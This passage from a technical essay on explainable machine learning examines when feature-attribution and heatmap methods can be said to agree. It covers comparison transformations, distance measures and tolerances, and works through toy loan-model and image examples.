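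### Loose goals and tight goals

These results create a dilemma for the agreement condition. If "the same goal" means explaining the same prediction, methods can disagree without anything being wrong. The three rows of scores for the toy model all explain the same prediction, but the Euclidean distance between the top and bottom rows is about 4.2. At any tolerance below that, the pair fails the agreement condition, even though both methods correctly calculated what they were designed to calculate.

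Suppose instead that the goal specifies the output, the features, the filling, the reference data and the treatment of interactions. For *X*₁, the goal might be to calculate the average change over all orders of adding the features, with marginal filling from this dataset. Only 1.5 fits this description, so any two methods with this goal are two ways of calculating the same number. Some methods are mathematically equivalent under suitable settings. Agreement between the methods is good evidence against a programming error or an unlucky sample, but it isn't evidence that 1.5 is more informative to the user than 0 or 3.

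Schuster and Boge's wider view of explanation makes the loose reading hard to defend. They take what they call a "strongly pluralist stance", on which different techniques can explain the same phenomenon and which is preferable depends on the context. They cite the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, who holds that science can have several acceptable explanations of a phenomenon at one time and counts this as a strength. Their examples include two different but compatible explanations of a rainbow. One deduces it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, and the other traces how sunlight enters raindrops and bends.

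The scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 don't contradict each other either, once each is labelled with how it treats interactions. Schuster and Boge describe methods that fail the agreement condition as giving "mutually incompatible results", and they conclude that nobody can trust the explanations. But a distance larger than ε shows only that two explanations differ. Schuster and Boge can keep both pluralism and the demand for agreement by requiring methods to agree only when they have the same goal. They would then need goals much narrower than "explaining an individual decision", and with such narrow goals, testing for agreement is again just a check on calculations.

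Freiesleben and König also object to XAI benchmarks because developers judge methods that other people built for other purposes. Explanatory robustness avoids part of this objection because it does not reward a property that one developer has optimised. But if researchers ignore purpose when choosing which methods to compare, a method built for an unusual purpose will fail just because it differs from the rest. Schuster and Boge would welcome domain-specific benchmarks to help clarify what explanations are for, which must be clear before anyone can apply their criterion.

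### Agreement on a claim

A workable middle ground is to require agreement on a particular claim instead of on whole sets of scores. In the toy model, all three treatments of interactions give *X*₃ a score of 1 and *X*₄ a score of 2, so the claim that *X*₄ contributed twice as much as *X*₃ holds under all of them. The claim that *X*₁ contributed more than *X*₃ holds if interactions are shared or counted in full, but not if they are ignored. *X*₄ is the most important feature under two of the treatments, while *X*₁ and *X*₂ tie for first place under the other.

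Because the methods compute different quantities and could have disagreed, this kind of agreement checks more than the arithmetic. It shows that a claim does not depend on a convention that the user may have no reason to prefer. Here, the claim about *X*₃ and *X*₄ holds throughout because neither feature interacts with any other. GRANITE can extend the range of such claims if each claim names its region, as in "among cases with *X*₂ = 1, each unit of *X*₁ adds 3".

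The drawback is that a failed test no longer counts against a method. When the three treatments disagree about *X*₁, the researcher should either withdraw the unqualified claim about its contribution or state which treatment the claim assumes. Each score remains correct for what it measures. This verdict is weaker than Schuster and Boge's, but it fits the wording of their criterion, which applies to explanations, not methods.

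The researcher also has to decide which methods to include before seeing the results, since adding an unusual one can make almost any claim fail the test. A reasonable rule is to fix the choices that change the user's question and vary those that do not. Permutation and conditional importance do not belong in the same test of "working day", because permutation importance measures whether the model uses the column, while conditional importance measures whether it could do without it. The three treatments of interactions do belong together if an applicant asks only how much the length of the loan contributed, since that question gives no reason to prefer one of them. If the applicant asks what the score would have been with a loan one year shorter, the bank can change that entry and run the model again instead of comparing explanation methods.

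## Converting heatmaps and attribution scores into a comparable form

Two methods with the same goal can return outputs that can't be compared directly. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, Integrated Gradients returns 150,528 scores, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. LIME might return 50, one for each superpixel. The comparison transformation φ in the agreement condition has to convert the two outputs to the same form before the distance between them can be measured.

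| Method | What receives a score | Scores for one photograph | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | Each colour value of each pixel | 150,528 | Often dropped |
| Integrated Gradients | Each colour value of each pixel | 150,528 | Kept |
| Grad-CAM | Each cell of a coarse grid | 196 in VGG-16, a common network | Negative values set to zero |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Each superpixel | Depends on the user, often tens | Kept |

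The outputs differ less in form for the loan model, where LIME and SHAP both return one number per column. But a tool that splits savings into yes/no categories returns several scores for that column, while another tool returns one.

Schuster and Boge write φ as a single function. They call its existence and definition "non-trivial" but suggest that it "can usually be found". In practice, defining φ involves a series of choices about units, resolution, colour, sign and scale, and each can change whether two methods agree.

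### Common units

A gradient measures how fast the output changes per unit of a feature, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores measure a feature's contribution in units of the output. Suppose a bank uses a neural network whose score falls by 0.01 for each extra month of the loan and rises by 0.00002 for each extra mark of savings. By gradient, loan length matters 500 times as much as savings. But if an applicant's loan is 10 months longer than average and their savings are 10,000 marks above average, loan length contributes about −0.1 and savings about +0.2, so savings ranks first.

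The usual conversion multiplies each gradient by the difference between the feature's value and a baseline. With a baseline of zero, this gives Gradient × Input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on several datasets. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients on every measure of agreement they tried, but Gradient × Input agreed strongly with it.

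For one of their models, a logistic regression, the reason is that Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and Gradient × Input are both proportional to a feature's weight times its value, so they must rank the features identically. The plain gradient is proportional to the weight alone. Multiplying it by the feature's value therefore changes what the score measures, from sensitivity to contribution, and not only its units.

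### Common resolution

A tiny example shows what happens when a researcher converts pixel scores into superpixel scores. Imagine a photograph of a bird with only 16 pixels. The top-left quadrant shows the head, the top-right the wing, the bottom-left a branch and the bottom-right the sky. A pixel method returns this heatmap:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
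| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME treats each quadrant as a superpixel and gives the head 0.7, the wing 0.3, and the branch and the sky 0.

Summing the pixel values gives the head 0.8 and the wing 1.2, and averaging them gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the wing ranks above the head either way. Taking the largest pixel value gives 0.8 and 0.3, so the head ranks higher, as it does with LIME. If each pair of scores is rescaled to add up to 1, the summed scores are 0.42 from LIME's and the maximum scores are 0.04 from them. At a tolerance of 0.2, the methods therefore disagree when pixel values are summed but agree when the largest is used.

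The right conversion depends on what the pixel scores measure. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline, and summing within superpixels preserves that total. Grad-CAM values have no meaningful total, so an average is easier to justify. The maximum preserves the strongest response but doesn't reflect how many pixels share it, and one noisy pixel can determine the score of a whole region.

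Sums and averages can also rank regions differently when the regions differ in size. A thousand pixels of sky at 0.001 each add up to 1, while 20 pixels of beak at 0.02 each add up to 0.4. The sky therefore ranks first by sum, even though the beak's average is 20 times higher. Superpixels vary in size because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes, they follow colours and edges so that each very probably lies within one object.

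Converting in the other direction means enlarging the coarse output. Software usually enlarges Grad-CAM's grid by interpolation, which fills in smooth transitions between neighbouring cells. In VGG-16 this turns 196 values into 50,176 but adds no information, so an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap can't match the fine detail in an Integrated Gradients heatmap, even if both are accurate.

The best-known figures on resolution and agreement come from Krishna and colleagues, who explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored superpixels, and the average rank correlation between them was 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph) both scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement could vary a lot with the granularity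 of the image.

That may be true, but their comparison changes the methods along with the resolution. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch superpixels on and off and fit a linear formula to the results, so they would probably agree better than most pairs at any resolution. A clean test would measure how well Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad agree on pixels, then add up the same scores within superpixels and measure agreement again.

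Researchers can sometimes avoid conversion by running both methods on the same units from the start, as Krishna and colleagues did with LIME and KernelSHAP. The results can differ from those obtained by converting afterwards. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports a reliability score, ISA, for methods that explain models of spoken language. In one group of tasks, aggregating fine-grained scores into words never brought ISA above 0.6, although aggregation should smooth out small variations. Methods that alter the input did much better on word-based tasks when they altered whole words. ISA appears to rate each method separately, so the result concerns reliability more than agreement between methods.

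To see why the two procedures differ, suppose a model outputs the larger of two pixel values, and both are 1. Setting either pixel to zero leaves the output at 1, so each has an importance of 0 by removal, and the sum is 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, so the region as a whole has an importance of 1, which can't be recovered by adding up the pixel scores in any way.

### Colour channels and signs

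A gradient method scores each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, but LIME gives each superpixel a single score, so comparing the two methods requires merging the colour scores. The options include adding them, adding their absolute values and keeping the largest. Tjoa and Guan (2020) added them in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They made artificial pictures of cells in which they knew which pixels distinguished one cell type from another, and compared several methods' heatmaps with the correct ones.

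One type of cell had a red border. Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM, gave negative scores in the green and blue channels, which makes sense if those colours are evidence against that type. But Tjoa and Guan point out that the negative scores offset the positive ones when the channels are summed, and they suspect that this harmed the method's results. If a pixel scores +0.6 for red and −0.3 for each of the other colours, the sum is 0, the same as for a pixel that has no effect on the network's output, whereas the sum of the absolute values is 1.2.

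The branch in the 16-pixel photograph raises the same problem between neighbouring pixels, one at +0.8 and the other at −0.8:

| Conversion | Head | Wing | Branch | Sky | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's own scores | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Head |
| Sum of pixels | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Wing |
| Largest pixel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | Head and branch |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | Branch |
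| Sum of positive pixels only | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Wing |

The branch looks as irrelevant as the sky when the signs are kept, but becomes the most important region when they are dropped. If the two pixels offset each other, removing the whole branch would not change the model's output. LIME's score of 0 would then be correct, and dropping the signs would create a false disagreement. Absolute values are better for finding which regions the network responds to at all.

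Often the signs of the scores can't be kept. If one method returns only the sizes of its scores, their signs can't be recovered, so the other method's signs have to be dropped too. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, but only after adding up the network's grids of responses. Setting the branch's negative pixel to zero before adding would give 0.8, while adding first gives 0.

Tjoa and Guan doubt that negative scores always count as evidence against a prediction. DeepLift, which compares the network's internal responses with those for a reference input, gave negative scores to some of the pixels that distinguished the cells. Judging from the heatmaps, they thought that taking absolute values would have given DeepLift much better recall (the share of relevant pixels that a heatmap marks). They compared each heatmap with a correct answer, so their results do not show how much dropping signs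 would change agreement between two methods.

### Rescaling

One method's scores may be much larger than another's even when their units and resolution match. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of 25 data scientists said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. They explained that LIME returns the coefficients of a linear formula, while SHAP's values add up to a probability.

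Tjoa and Guan divide every score in a heatmap by the largest absolute score, so the results fall between −1 and 1. Another option is to divide by the sum of the absolute scores. Both discard the overall size, so a heatmap with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 becomes identical to one with 0.008 and 0.004. This is harmless if the two methods use different units. If both are supposed to measure changes in the same output, a hundredfold gap probably means that one program has an error, which rescaling hides.

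Dividing by the largest score also gives one extreme pixel a lot of influence. If a single pixel scores 10 and no other exceeds 1, the rest end up at 0.1 or less. Tjoa and Guan tried to limit this by clamping the scores. After dividing by the largest score, they set values above 0.1 to 0.1 and values below −0.1 to −0.1, then added up the colours. This changed the heatmaps' measured accuracy, most clearly for two of their three networks, but did not reliably improve it.

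Clamping before merging the colours can reverse the sign of a pixel's total score. If a pixel has rescaled scores of 1 for red and −0.1 each for green and blue, they add up to 0.8 without clamping. Clamping that reduces the red score to 0.1 changes the total to −0.1.

Replacing scores with ranks removes differences in scale and fits what practitioners do, since most of those interviewed compared the top features and their order. But ranking discards the size of the gap between scores, so 0.51 and 0.49 are treated the same as 0.99 and 0.01. It also requires a rule for ties. According to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), LIME for images usually includes a sparsity penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Thirty superpixels might then share last place in LIME's ranking, while a gradient method gives each a slightly different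 score.

### What Shap-CAM converts

Schuster and Boge give one example of a comparison transformation, Shap-CAM, which they write makes Shapley values comparable with heatmaps by generating heatmaps from them. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a new heatmap method that calculates its own Shapley values from the network and the photograph. The method does not take SHAP's output and redraw it as a heatmap.

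Shap-CAM works on the grid of the network's last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does. It treats every cell of the grid as a player in a game whose payoff is the probability of the predicted class:

1. The method sets every cell to the average value of the whole layer.
2. It restores the cells one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the probability.
3. It repeats this for many random orders, 10,000 by default, and averages the changes for each cell.
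4. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

Shap-CAM does not take SHAP scores as input, and Zheng and colleagues do not compare it with SHAP. They present it as an improvement on Grad-CAM and similar methods. In one test on 2,000 photographs, they showed the network only what each heatmap highlighted. The network's confidence fell by an average of 28.0 per cent with Shap-CAM's heatmaps and 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM's (a smaller fall is better).

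In the notation of the agreement condition, Shap-CAM is therefore a second method, *F̂*, and not the transformation φ. Comparing it with Grad-CAM still requires a transformation. Both methods score the same grid, but Shapley values can be negative and Grad-CAM's values can't, so φ only has to reconcile their signs and scales.

Shap-CAM can't substitute for SHAP on the same photograph either, because the two methods calculate Shapley values for different games, and the values may differ. KernelSHAP hides parts of the picture, while Shap-CAM overwrites cells inside the network. By the last layer, each cell has combined information from a large area of the picture, so the cell over the bird's head may be responding partly to the wing.

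This leaves the claim that a transformation "can usually be found" without an example. The claim is probably still true for images, because we can add up pixel scores within superpixels or copy a superpixel's score to all its pixels. It is less convincing for other kinds of explanation, and Schuster and Boge intend their criteria to apply to all XAI techniques. For example, a counterfactual explanation for a rejected loan applicant might be that a 12-month loan would have been approved. We could convert this into scores by giving loan length a 1 and every other feature a 0, but we would lose the figure of 12 months.

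Finding a transformation is easier than choosing between them. In the 16-pixel example, several were available, and they gave conflicting results. Schuster and Boge ask only for a "suitable" transformation and don't give a way to test whether one is suitable.

### Transformations that create agreement

Heavy blurring can make any two methods appear to agree, because it brings every heatmap close to the same uniform grey square. Suppose one 16-pixel heatmap puts a score of 1 on the top-left pixel and another puts it on the bottom-right pixel. The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. A blur that spreads 90 per cent of each pixel's score evenly over the picture reduces the distance to 0.14, which is within a tolerance of 0.2.

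Reducing a heatmap to a few numbers can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap's total score fell inside a box drawn around the object. For VGG-16, the averages for Shap-CAM, Grad-CAM and two related methods were nearly the same, between 39.95 and 40.45 per cent. But Shap-CAM and Grad-CAM differed by nearly 20 percentage points on the test of the network's confidence.

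The distinctness condition rules out the grey square, because explanations of very different cases also come out identical, but it does not rule out every bad transformation. Let φ be a table that pairs LIME's scores for each of 100 photographs with Grad-CAM's heatmap for the same photograph. As long as LIME never gives two photographs identical scores, the table can turn each set of scores into the matching heatmap, so the distance is always zero. For two different photographs, the distinctness condition then compares one Grad-CAM heatmap with another, and LIME's quality has no effect on the result.

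This could happen by accident if someone trained a neural network to translate LIME scores into Grad-CAM heatmaps, since a large enough network can memorize its training examples. Researchers who train a transformation should therefore fit it on one set of photographs and test agreement on another.

A useful check on blurring is to blur heatmaps that have no reason to agree, such as one method's heatmap for a bird and another's for a truck. If these also fall within the tolerance, agreement between two methods' heatmaps for the same photograph means little. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which compares explanations of text models, similarly reports how far agreement exceeds a baseline, because some ways of comparing explanations make agreement easy.

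### The direction of the conversion

The agreement condition transforms only the second method's output, but it doesn't specify which method comes second, and the order can change the result. Suppose a pixel method gives one pixel of the bird's head 0.7, one pixel of the wing 0.3 and every other pixel 0. Added up by quadrant, its scores are identical to LIME's, so the distance is 0. Converting LIME's output into pixels instead, by dividing each quadrant's score equally among its four pixels, gives 0.175 to each pixel in the head's quadrant and 0.075 to each pixel in the wing's. The distance from the heatmap is then about 0.66, so the methods fail the condition at a tolerance of 0.2.

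The two results differ because adding up pixels discards their positions within the quadrant, and dividing a score equally does not recover them. The coarse comparison is fairer here because LIME does not score individual pixels. Passing it shows only that the methods agree about the head and the wing, and is not evidence that the network relies on a particular pixel.

Researchers often convert both outputs into a third form, such as ranks. This requires two transformations, but Schuster and Boge's formula has only one. Rewriting the condition as *d*(φ₁(*X*), φ₂(*X̂*)) < ε would cover this case. It would also remove the arbitrary choice of which output to convert, though researchers would still have to choose the common form.

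Three options at each of the five steps give 243 possible transformations. If researchers try many of them and report the one with the best agreement, they can make almost any pair of methods look consistent. Tjoa and Guan faced a similar choice in deciding how high a pixel's score must be for it to count as marked. They tried about 55 settings and reported both the average and the best result for each picture. The average is more informative, because selecting the best setting requires knowing the answer.

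The safest approach is to choose the transformation before seeing any explanations and to justify it by what the scores measure. Researchers can then report whether other reasonable choices change the verdict. For the 16-pixel photograph, they would report that LIME and the heatmap agree on the head when the heatmap is converted by taking the strongest pixel, but disagree when it is converted by adding the pixels up.

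### Word pieces, words and sentences

Text needs the same steps. Many language models split rare words into pieces, called tokens, and represent each piece by a long list of numbers. The text classifier that Krishna and colleagues tested uses 300 numbers per word. A gradient method scores each number, so someone has to merge 300 scores per word, compared with three per pixel, and again choose whether to keep their signs.

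The next step is to combine the scores for the pieces of a word into one score for the whole word. Suppose a model rates the mood of business news and a method gives "un" −0.5 and "profitable" +0.4. The sum for "unprofitable" is −0.1, which makes the word look nearly irrelevant, although deleting it might change the rating a great deal. Summing absolute values gives 0.9 but no longer shows that the word counts against the company. Sums also tend to be larger for words that the model splits into many pieces.

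In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) combined token scores into sentence scores. They compared four methods on models that summarize news articles. Their software used full stops to find sentences, so they first had to mark the full stops in initials, web addresses and decimal numbers to avoid splitting sentences there.

They found a good deal of disagreement and reduced it by dividing each article into groups of related sentences and explaining a separate summary of each group. Part of the improvement may have come from having fewer sentences to choose from. If two methods each picked three sentences at random, they would share 15 per cent of their choices on average in an article of 20 sentences and 60 per cent in a group of five. The model also wrote a new summary for each group, so the methods were no longer explaining the same output.

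*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* compares methods on single tokens and on phrases, and notes that methods agree more easily when they select more tokens, since this brings in more phrases. Its measure ignores tokens that both methods rate as unimportant. Most words in a long text have little influence on the output, so counting all of them as agreement would inflate the score.

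### Comparing rules with attribution scores

A decision rule has no scores. A rule from the loan model might be "if the loan is longer than 24 months and savings are below 100 marks, the applicant is a bad risk". XALIGN, the interface that Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built, converts both such rules and attribution scores into a grid, with features along one side and ranges of values along the other, so that they can be compared.

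For the rules, each cell holds the number of rules from the forest's 200 trees that include that range and lead to the chosen class. For the attribution methods, each cell holds the average signed score for the applicants in that range, out of 300 test applicants whose predictions were explained.

Both conversions lose information. The rule above becomes one entry for the length of the loan and another for savings, so the "and" between them disappears. The three experts who tried XALIGN found that it showed which features mattered but made it harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction. Averaging the attribution scores causes the same cancellation as the branch did. If half the applicants in a range score +0.2 for a feature and the other half score −0.2, the cell is as blank as if the feature had no effect.

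On the German Credit data, rules and attribution scores match well for savings below 100 marks, which every measure links to "bad risk". For an overdrawn current account, all three attribution methods indicate "bad risk", but the rule counts show no clear direction. For other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agree with each other, but the rules indicate the opposite. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about this feature.

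Their second case suggests that the conversion itself can produce such conflicts. They trained a forest to sort 2,148 weather events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a simulation, in observations or in both. An event's lowest altitude appeared in many rules for all three classes, but its average attributions were close to zero. This fits their warning about rule counts, because a split deep in a tree adds rules even if few cases reach it. So a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the rules or the attribution scores are wrong.

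A better transformation would weight each rule by the number of applicants it covers. It could also subtract the counts for "good risk" rules from those for "bad risk" rules, which would give the results a sign and allow a numerical comparison. Weighting each condition by how much it changes the predicted probability would be a further improvement, but it would turn the rules into another set of attribution scores calculated from the same trees as TreeSHAP's. Agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence than agreement between methods that work differently.

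## Choosing the distance measure and the tolerance

Once two explanations have the same form, the agreement condition requires a distance *d* between them and a tolerance ε. Schuster and Boge ask only for "a suitable metric". The choice matters because the same two explanations can agree under one reasonable measure and disagree under another.

### Measures for lists of scores

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they count as disagreement, then defined six measures of agreement, which are the first six in the table. The first four compare only the *k* most important features in each explanation, ranked by absolute score.

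| Measure | What it calculates | What makes no difference to it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both explanations include | Order within the top *k*, signs |
| Sign agreement | The same, but a shared feature counts only if its sign matches | Order within the top *k* |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top *k* places that the same feature holds in both | Signs |
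| Signed rank agreement | The same, but a place counts only if the sign matches too | Gaps between scores |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | Gaps between scores |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | Gaps between scores |
| Pearson correlation | How closely one set of scores follows a rising straight-line function of the other | Multiplying all scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them |
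| Euclidean distance | Square root of the summed squared differences | Which features the differences fall on |

All but the last are similarities, so researchers subtract them from 1 to get a distance.

Rank agreement can be very strict. Suppose one method ranks the top four features as savings, loan length, age and loan size, and another ranks them as employment, savings, loan length and age. The lists share three of four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. But no feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

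Rank correlation gives every place the same weight. With four features, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use rank-biased overlap instead. It measures how much two rankings overlap in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages the results, giving the shorter lists more weight. With their settings, swapping the top two of four features gives 0.75 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.95.

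*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the order within the top *k* and treats all lower features as tied. With 20 features and a *k* of 5, each feature outside the top five gets rank 13, the average of places 6 to 20. The distance is the sum of the differences in rank, so reordering the features outside the top five doesn't change it. But the study breaks ties alphabetically before it picks the top *k*, and this can create agreement. If two methods give non-zero scores to only the same three features, the study fills the other two places in both lists with the same features, chosen alphabetically.

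### Three explanations and two verdicts

Suppose three methods explain one applicant's score, and each method's scores add up to 1.

| | Length of loan | Savings | Age | Size of loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

B differs from A by 0.02 on every feature, which is just enough to swap the ranks of age and loan size. C ranks the features in the same order as A but assigns nearly all the attribution to loan length.

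| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 1 | C |
| Rank agreement, top 4 | 0.5 | 1 | C |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.83 | 1 | C |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 1 | C |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.88 | B |
| Euclidean distance | 0.04 | 0.56 | B |

At a tolerance of 0.1, A agrees with C but not B if the distance is one minus the Spearman correlation, and with B but not C if it is the Euclidean distance.

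The better verdict depends on what the applicant will learn from the explanation. If the bank names only the two main reasons, all three explanations give the same answer. If the applicant asks how much savings mattered, A and B give 0.30 and 0.32 while C gives 0.02, so the Euclidean verdict is easier to defend. But Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the scores. If B's method reported percentages (48, 32, 9 and 11), its distance from A would rise to about 59, while every correlation would stay the same.

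### Which measures are metrics

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical things, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Schuster and Boge probably use the word in this strict sense. They allow a divergence, a looser kind of distance, for comparing predictions, but they don't extend this to comparing explanations.

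Unlike Euclidean distance, one minus a correlation is not a metric, because it can be zero for two different lists of scores. A and C have a Spearman correlation of 1, so their distance would be zero although their scores are very different. Pearson correlation has the same problem. The scores (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0, −0.1) correlate perfectly, although only the second list contains a negative score.

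One minus a correlation can also break the triangle inequality. Take three methods that rank three features:

1. Length of loan, savings, age
2. Length of loan, age, savings
3. Age, length of loan, savings

Each order comes from swapping two neighbours in the previous one, so consecutive orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5. The first and third orders have a correlation of −0.5 and a distance of 1.5, which is greater than the total distance of 1.0 when going through the second.

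At a tolerance of 0.6, the first method agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree, and their rankings are negatively correlated. Such chains can occur with any measure, but with a metric, the triangle inequality keeps the two outer methods within twice the tolerance of each other. With one minus the Spearman correlation, they can be up to four times the tolerance apart, because this quantity is proportional to a squared distance between ranks. The earlier argument that passing both conditions constrains each method individually also relied on the triangle inequality, so its bound does not hold for this measure.

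Taking the square root restores the triangle inequality, as the three distances become 0.71, 0.71 and 1.22. Another option is Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method, uses (1 − τ)/2 with a correction for ties. Without ties, this distance is a metric on rankings and equals the share of pairs in opposite orders, or one minus pairwise rank agreement.

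*MCIR* compares top features using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. This is a metric on sets, but its values are not interchangeable with feature agreement. Two top-five lists with three features in common have a feature agreement of 0.6 and a Jaccard similarity of 3/7, about 0.43.

These repaired distances still give a distance of zero between A and C. That is acceptable if the researcher treats ranking the features, or picking the top ones, as part of the comparison transformation. A and C are then identical after the transformation, and the claim of agreement covers only the order of their features.

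### Measures for heatmaps

The measures above treat a heatmap as a list of pixels, without regard to their positions. If two heatmaps each highlight a single, different pixel, the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps is the same whether the two pixels are neighbours or at opposite ends of the photograph.

The overlap of top regions has the same limitation. The researcher keeps, for example, the top 10 per cent of pixels in each heatmap and divides the area of the two regions' intersection by the area of their union. Regions that don't overlap score 0 however far apart they are, and the order of the pixels inside the regions doesn't affect the score.

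Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two heatmaps window by window and averages the results. For two windows with means *m* and *n*, standard deviations *s* and *t*, and covariance *v*, it is

SSIM = (2*mn* + *c*₁)(2*v* + *c*₂) / ((*m*² + *n*² + *c*₁)(*s*² + *t*² + *c*₂))

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and so do two blank windows. This inflates agreement between sparse heatmaps. If each heatmap lights up one window out of 100, and the two windows are different, the other 98 are blank in both and the average is about 0.98. One minus SSIM also need not obey the triangle inequality.

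Earth mover's distance takes position into account. It treats each heatmap as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is score times distance moved. If each heatmap highlights a single pixel, the earth mover's distance is 1 when the two pixels are neighbours and 100 when they are 100 pixels apart. It is a metric as long as both heatmaps have the same total and no negative scores, so researchers must first drop the signs and rescale the scores to a common total.

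The earth mover's distance between two explanations is small if one highlights a pixel on the edge of the bird's beak and the other highlights the neighbouring pixel of sky. If the aim is to find out whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background, it is better to add up each explanation's scores within the bird and within the sky and compare the totals.

### The dispute over rank correlation

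In the past, researchers explaining text classifiers measured agreement mainly with Kendall's τ. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argued for Pearson correlation instead. In their toy example, two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. The other gives the first six scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01 and gives "great" 0.80. Both methods identify "great" as the important word, so the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Kendall's τ is −0.43 because the methods rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders.

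The example is convincing, but Jukić and colleagues' experimental evidence is weaker. They found higher Pearson than Kendall values across four datasets and two models, and took this as a sign that Kendall's τ penalises trivial differences. But the two measures run on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.30. For two methods that explained a classifier of subjective and objective film snippets, they reported 0.45 and 0.31, so the difference in scale can account for the gap. It doesn't fully account for the gap on film reviews, where two other methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.94, which would correspond to a τ of about 0.78, but the reported τ was 0.68. This comparison is only rough because attribution scores are not normally distributed.

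Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, used both Pearson and Spearman correlation. They give one pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different ranks, and another with a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83. They consider each pair to agree in some sense that people recognise. The second pair is doubtful, because its two explanations give each feature scores of the same size. The negative correlation must therefore come from opposite signs, which ranking by size alone ignores. If one method scores an applicant's savings as helping and another scores them as hurting, the applicant would hardly call that agreement.

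Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed how much the choice of measure affects comparisons between explanation methods. They applied five methods to up to 100 small networks per dataset and ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least agreement. On a breast cancer dataset, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were the second-closest pair for every network by Euclidean distance, but typically the furthest apart by the overlap of their top features.

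Scale is a likely reason. Gradient-based scores fell in a narrow range, while LIME and KernelSHAP scores could differ by more than 1, so two gradient methods would look close by Euclidean distance whichever features they highlighted. A constant difference in scale could also explain why the Euclidean ranking of pairs was much the same from network to network (an average rank correlation of 0.94 on the breast cancer data, against 0.66 for top features). Müller and colleagues advise against relying on either kind of measure alone.

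Later work has not settled the dispute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compromises by combining each image region's ranks over a dataset, then applying Pearson correlation to the combined ranks without ranking them again. Spearman correlation gave similar trends but was slightly less stable when regions nearly tied.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distance can make explanations look more stable than they are. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and input, with different random reference data, and counted how often two runs differed by more than a threshold taken from simulated random explanations. The share of pairs that did so rounded to 0 per cent with Euclidean distance, but with the Jaccard distance between the top three features it reached 49 per cent for a neural network trained on credit data.

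Their two thresholds are not equally strict, however. The Euclidean one comes from random divisions of a fixed total of 0.4, whatever the size of the real scores. If an applicant's scores add up to much less than 0.4, the distance might stay under the threshold even after a complete reshuffle. The most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs for the same network and data, which is more telling and needs no threshold.

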